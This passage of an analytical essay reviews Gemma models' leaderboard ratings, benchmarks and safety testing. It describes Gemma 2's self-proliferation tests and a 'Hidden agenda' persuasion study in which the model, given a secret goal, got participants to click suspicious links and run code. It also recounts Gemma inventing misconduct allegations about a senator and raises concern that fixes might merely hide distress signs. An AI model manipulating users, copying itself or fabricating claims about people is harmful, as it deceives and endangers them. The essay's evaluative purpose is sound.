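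The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* relies on Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, for human opinion and has no human study like the one for Gemma 2. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which Gemma's reward models also use. A 400-point lead means the higher-rated model has ten-to-one odds of winning a vote against the other.

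Gemma 2 27B was rated 1220. Gemma 3 27B had a preliminary rating of 1338, which tied it for ninth place and put it above DeepSeek-V3 (1318), a model with 671 billion parameters. A 118-point lead means voters should prefer Gemma 3 to Gemma 2 about 66% of the time.

A few weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million votes on 243 models and argued, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, that Arena's rules favoured large companies. Arena had let some developers test many versions of a model privately, release the best and keep the other scores unpublished. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The researchers named Google as another main beneficiary and estimated that it had received 19.2% of all the data from the site. When they raised the share of Arena data in a training mix from zero to 70%, their model's win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from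 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

LMArena disputed parts of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Much of that disagreement is about labels. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and a further 29.7% for open-weight models such as Gemma, for a total of 38.6%. LMArena also rejected the claim that testing before release could add 100 points, saying the numbers behind it had nothing to do with Arena. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Arena said it tries to meet all developers' requests for testing.

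The organisers stressed that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. The software developer Simon Willison replied that this misses the main point, because a company can still test dozens of versions and release whichever scores highest.

Willison is right about the incentive, but luck alone would add little to a model's score. Gemma 3's rating had a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points. If a developer tested ten equally good versions with that margin and picked the highest, the chosen version's score would be about 7 points too high on average. The larger concern is that a developer can use repeated tests and Arena data to learn what Arena's voters like, such as a certain tone or layout, and choose the version that best fits those tastes. A model chosen this way does win more votes on Arena, but it may be no more useful elsewhere. Google also enters its Gemini models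 in Arena, so findings about the company as a whole don't show how much Gemma 3 gained.

### Gemma 4

According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the team kept "a similar post-training approach" for the next generation in 2026. The main addition was a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The team did not explain how it trained this mode or which rewards it used.

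| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 20.8 | 89.2 | 37.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 29.1 | 80.0 | 44.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 84.3 | 43.4 |
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 67.6 | 85.2 | 60.0 |
| IFEval | 90.4 | 98.9 | 94.6 |

E2B is the smallest Gemma 4 model, with 2.3 billion effective parameters. It clearly beats Gemma 3 27B in mathematics and coding but trails it on MMLU Pro, which depends more on stored knowledge.

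On Arena, in June 2026, Gemma 4 31B had a rating of 1451 and Gemma 3 27B had 1366, which implies that voters would choose the newer model about 62% of the time. A second Gemma 4 model, which has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each token, had 1438. Gemma 3's rating was 1338 in March 2025, but ratings depend on which other models are on the site and how it calculates them, so only ratings from the same date are comparable.

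The gap in votes is much smaller than the gap in mathematics, perhaps because many everyday prompts don't need long reasoning. The benchmark comparison also favors Gemma 4 because its scores come from thinking mode, which Gemma 3 lacks. Scores for Gemma 4 with thinking off would help separate the effect of the extra reasoning from that of better training, but the team's main comparison doesn't include them.

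## Safety training and safety testing in the reports

The team changed its safety training much less than the rest of its training recipe between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, but it published considerably less safety testing for Gemma 3.

### What the training is meant to prevent

For both generations, the team followed Google's policies for Gemini, the company's main family of closed models, and tried to prevent six kinds of content:

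- sexual abuse and exploitation of children
- personal information that could lead to harm, such as Social Security numbers
- hate speech and harassment
- dangerous or malicious content, including promotion of self-harm and instructions for harmful activities
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific or medical consensus

The team filtered the pre-training text much as it had for the first Gemma, then used SFT and RLHF to steer the assistants away from harmful answers. The team did not publish how much text the filters removed or compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, so how much each step contributed is unknown.

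To reduce made-up answers, the team also included training examples that encourage hedging and refusal, as it had for the first Gemma. Both reports repeat the claim that these examples help, but neither gives figures. A model can make fewer errors by refusing more often, so readers would need both its error rate and its refusal rate to judge the result. For instance, Gemma 3 27B's score of 10.0 on SimpleQA doesn't show whether the model declined most of the other questions or invented answers to them.

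### Safety ratings and benchmarks for Gemma 2

The team asked human raters to compare Gemma's answers to safety prompts with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The score in the last column is the share of wins plus half the share of ties.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 37.4% | 10.8% | 51.8% | 42.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 9% | 38% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.2% | 19.2% | 28.3% | 57.8% |
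| Gemma 2 27B | 49.6% | 10.8% | 39.6% | 55% |

The 9B row adds up to only 95.7%, and the team didn't explain why. Even so, all three new models beat GPT-4o, while the old one lost to it. The team gave no margins of error for these scores, so the small differences between the new models may be noise. It also didn't report how often each model refused. A flat refusal is usually a safe answer, so Gemma 2 may have won partly by refusing more.

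Results on public benchmarks were more mixed. Lower scores are better on the first two tests below, and higher scores on the others.

| Test | Gemma 1.1 2B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 1.1 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (toxicity about minority groups) | 29.64 | 48.32 | 38.75 | 39.30 |
| RealToxicity (toxicity in general) | 7.03 | 8.16 | 8.04 | 8.25 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (stereotypes) | 58.97 | 83.20 | 86.06 | 88.58 |
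| Winogender (gender bias) | 50.14 | 52.91 | 57.64 | 79.17 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 44.24 | 43.72 | 45.34 | 50.27 |

The new models were mostly better at avoiding stereotypes, but the smallest one did much worse on ToxiGen, and the team did not discuss why. That model also won most of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so people can rate a model well overall even when it has become much worse on a specific kind of harm.

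### Dangerous-capability tests for Gemma 2

The team also tested Gemma 2 27B for abilities that could contribute to extreme harm and compared it with Gemini models on the same tests.

| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (easier hacking challenges) | 34 of 76 | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 |
| Google's internal hacking challenges | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
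| Hack the Box (hacking) | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Self-proliferation tasks | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Self-proliferation milestones | 22 of 45 | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 |

In the hacking challenges, the model had to break into a simulated server and retrieve secret information. On a related multiple-choice test of spotting security flaws in code, it did little better than chance on three of the four main datasets.

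Self-proliferation means that an AI agent sets up copies of itself on other machines and acquires the resources to keep them running. One task was to install an open language model on a cloud server. Gemma 2 completed none of the tasks, not even the easiest, which was installing a Bitcoin wallet. A score of zero doesn't show how close a model came, so the team also tested individual steps, and Gemma 2 completed about half of them. The team also estimated how much information an expert would have to supply for the model to finish every task. Gemma 2 needed 12,462 bits and Gemini 1.5 Pro needed 11,046.

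To test persuasion, the team ran four studies with people it recruited online:

- In "Charm offensive", participants and the model played two old friends catching up. Afterwards 80% said they felt a personal connection, and 75% would talk to it again.
- In "Hidden agenda", participants thought the chatbot was there to help them learn, but it had a secret goal. It got 34% of them to click a suspicious link, 9% to look up an email address and 11% to run unreadable code.
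- In "Money talks", the model tried to persuade people to donate part of a £20 bonus to charity. They gave about as much as people who hadn't talked to a chatbot.
- In "Web of lies", it argued for the right or the wrong answer to simple factual questions. Arguing for the right answer shifted beliefs towards it by 18% on average. Arguing for the wrong one had no measurable effect, whereas human persuaders moved people 23% towards the wrong answer.

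Gemma 2 was therefore good at building rapport but poor at most of the other skills tested. The team suspected that people clicked the link partly because they trusted the paid-study setting. The tests are reasonable evidence that the model could not carry out a serious attack by itself in 2024, but weaker evidence of how much it could help a skilled person.

### Fewer tests for Gemma 3

For Gemma 3, the team ran a "streamlined set" of evaluations. Human raters checked answers to a large number of adversarial prompts against the six policies, and the team used multiple-choice questions to test the model's knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team described both the violation rate and this knowledge as low but gave no figures. It had run both checks on Gemma 2. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* does not include equivalents of Gemma 2's hacking, self-proliferation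 and persuasion tests, or of its human safety ratings.

The team reasoned that thoroughly testing a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. It didn't name the more capable model, but Gemini is the obvious candidate.

Relying on a stronger model's test results makes sense when that model fails. If Gemini can't install a Bitcoin wallet unaided, Gemma probably can't either. But when the stronger model succeeds, its result doesn't show how the weaker one would do. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved most of the easier hacking challenges, while a direct test showed that Gemma 2 solved fewer than half. The team checked weapons-related knowledge again because Gemma 3 was better at science and mathematics. Gemma 3 was also far better at coding, which seems an equally good reason to repeat the hacking tests.

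A larger problem is that Google has less control over Gemma than over Gemini. It can filter Gemini's inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, and correct or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this to a copy of Gemma on someone else's computer. An ability that is tolerable in Gemini may therefore not be tolerable in Gemma. Users can also weaken a model's safety behaviour by training it further, and Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that this increased dangerous capabilities more in larger models in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* acknowledges that irreversible releases require rigorous risk assessment, which makes the missing figures harder to justify.

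Google offers safety tools that developers can add. ShieldGemma 2, a 4-billion-parameter classifier built on Gemma 3, labels images that are dangerous, sexually explicit or violent. The Responsible Generative AI Toolkit includes a tool for comparing models' answers, a method for building safety classifiers from a few examples, and a platform for debugging prompts. These tools help developers who want a safe product, but anyone who wants harmful output can leave them out.

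### The "negligible effect" argument

From Gemma 1 to Gemma 3, the team argued that each release would have a "negligible effect" on overall risk because stronger models were already available. Someone planning serious harm would presumably choose the most capable model they could get, so releasing a weaker one adds little risk.

The best objection is that Gemma's main attraction is how much it can do for its size. A person with one good graphics card can run the compressed 27B model but not the far larger DeepSeek-V3. The team also advertised that Gemma 3 had a higher Arena rating than DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that relies on larger models being more dangerous. And if every developer reasons this way, open models can become much more capable through a series of releases that each looked negligible.

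One reply is that people who can't run a large open model themselves can usually rent access to one. Arena also measures what voters like, which has little to do with skill at hacking or weapons design. A release that stays behind the best open models doesn't add to the gradual rise. On balance, the argument is fairly convincing for deliberate misuse that requires a very capable model. It is much weaker for accidental harm, because the existence of stronger models doesn't help a real person to whom Gemma attributes an invented crime.

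In both the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 reports, the team said it had received no reports of malicious use. This is weak evidence that no misuse occurred, because people who misuse a private copy have no reason to tell Google.

### Memorization of training text

A model that reproduces its training text can expose private or copyrighted material. The team tested for this by giving the models 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether the next 50 matched the original. Gemma 2 reproduced fewer than 0.1% of the samples exactly, and Gemma 3 reproduced an even smaller share. For Gemma 3, near-copies, which differ from the original by up to 10%, were about 24 times as common as exact copies. An automated scan found a tiny amount of personal information in Gemma 2's memorized outputs, none of it highly sensitive, and no personal information in Gemma 3's. These results are reassuring, though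 other ways of prompting the models might extract more.

### Policy compliance in outside tests

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, graded Gemma 2 9B "Very Good" in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which covers 12 kinds of hazard. The grade means that Gemma gave fewer than half as many violating answers as a reference based on the safest small open-weight models. GPT-4o received only "Good" (SiliconANGLE, 2024). These grades support the Gemma team's own finding that Gemma 2 was safer than GPT-4o, although the benchmark uses artificial single prompts and AI judges.

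Gemma 3 did badly in a smaller test a year later. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that fights antisemitism, tested 17 open models in December 2025 for *The Safety Divide*. Gemma 3 had the lowest "guardrail score", 57 out of 100, while Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, 84. In one case, a prompt requested the addresses of synagogues and nearby gun shops in an Ohio city. Gemma 3 gave addresses, nearly all of them wrong, and barely acknowledged the danger.

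The score is crude. The researchers ran ten prompts ten times on each model and searched the answers for certain words and phrases. An answer condemning racism could count as harmful because it contained the word "racist", although the researchers also reviewed answers by hand. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 99 largely by refusing almost everything, and ADL left it out of most of the results. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that Gemma 3 is less safe than its competitors, but the individual answers are better evidence that its safety training has gaps. The Gemma team called the violation rate "low" without giving a figure, so readers can't tell from it how common those gaps are.

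### A false claim about a senator

In autumn 2025, Gemma answered a question about US Senator Marsha Blackburn with invented allegations of sexual misconduct and links to fake news articles. Blackburn complained, and Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its web platform for developers. Google said it had never meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions, and kept the model available to developers through an API, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025).

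Blackburn rejected this response in a letter of 21 November, which her office published in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). She wrote that Google had called such fabrications an unavoidable feature of language models and said that removing Gemma from AI Studio sufficiently reduced the risk. She replied that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She also pointed out that Gemini did not invent allegations when asked the same question, and took this as proof that Google could have prevented the harm.

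Blackburn is right that removing Gemma from AI Studio does not affect copies elsewhere. Her comparison with Gemini shows that this error was avoidable, but it does not show that Google knows how to stop small models from inventing facts in general. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 44.3 on SimpleQA, more than four times Gemma 3 27B's score, so it has much more knowledge to draw on. A model with less knowledge depends more on recognising when to decline, which the hedging and refusal examples were supposed to teach. The case also shows that tests of a stronger model may not predict how a weaker one will behave, since Gemini answered well and Gemma did not.

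Defamation is not one of the six categories in the Gemma reports, though MLCommons includes it among its hazards.

### Distress-like replies

The six categories also leave out expressions of frustration. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. An AI judge rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. After eight turns, more than 70% of Gemma 3 27B's conversations had reached 5 or higher. Some replies were abject apologies, and others deteriorated into capital letters and rows of sad faces. Gemini models expressed milder frustration, while every model from other developers stayed below 1%.

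Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor of Google, and the judge was an Anthropic model. But a second judge, an OpenAI model, gave scores within one point of the first in 78% of a sample, and the gap between Gemma and the other models is very large. The replies don't establish that Gemma feels anything, but they are a practical problem because a model that gives up or becomes incoherent under mild criticism is unreliable.

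Post-training seems to be responsible for Gemma's expressions of frustration. When Soligo and colleagues had models continue the same calm openings, the Gemma assistant introduced strong frustration in 6% of cases, compared with 2% for the Gemma model before post-training. The Qwen and OLMo assistants, from other developers, never did. Gemma might have learned this behavior from its unnamed teacher model, since Gemini shows it too.

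The researchers largely fixed the problem with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Training on only 280 pairs reduced the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss on mathematics or reasoning tests. The Gemma team could probably have corrected the problem with little effort if it had tested for it. Soligo and colleagues still prefer that developers prevent the problem during the original training, because a later fix in a more capable model might hide the signs of distress and leave the cause in place.

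In *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma* (2026), Dhoot and Shah found that Gemma 4 still expressed more frustration as the criticism continued, but far less than Gemma 3 did. When they edited earlier replies to sound frustrated, Gemma 4 soon returned to a calmer tone, while Gemma 3 continued to sound frustrated. They could not tell whether Google had fixed the underlying problem or had only trained the model not to express frustration.

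### Safety claims and licence for Gemma 4

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* claims "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, with few unjustified refusals. The team tested the models without safety filters, which was right because people will run them that way, but again gave no figures for violations or refusals. The report says Gemma 4 goes through the same safety evaluations as Gemini, but gives no results for hacking, self-proliferation or persuasion. Its discussion of risk no longer includes the "negligible effect" argument.

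Google also changed the licence. The first Gemma's terms of use banned certain harmful applications. This gave Google a contractual basis for objecting to misuse, although the team admitted that it could not prevent bad actors from retraining the model. Gemma 4 has an Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the models and does not list prohibited uses.
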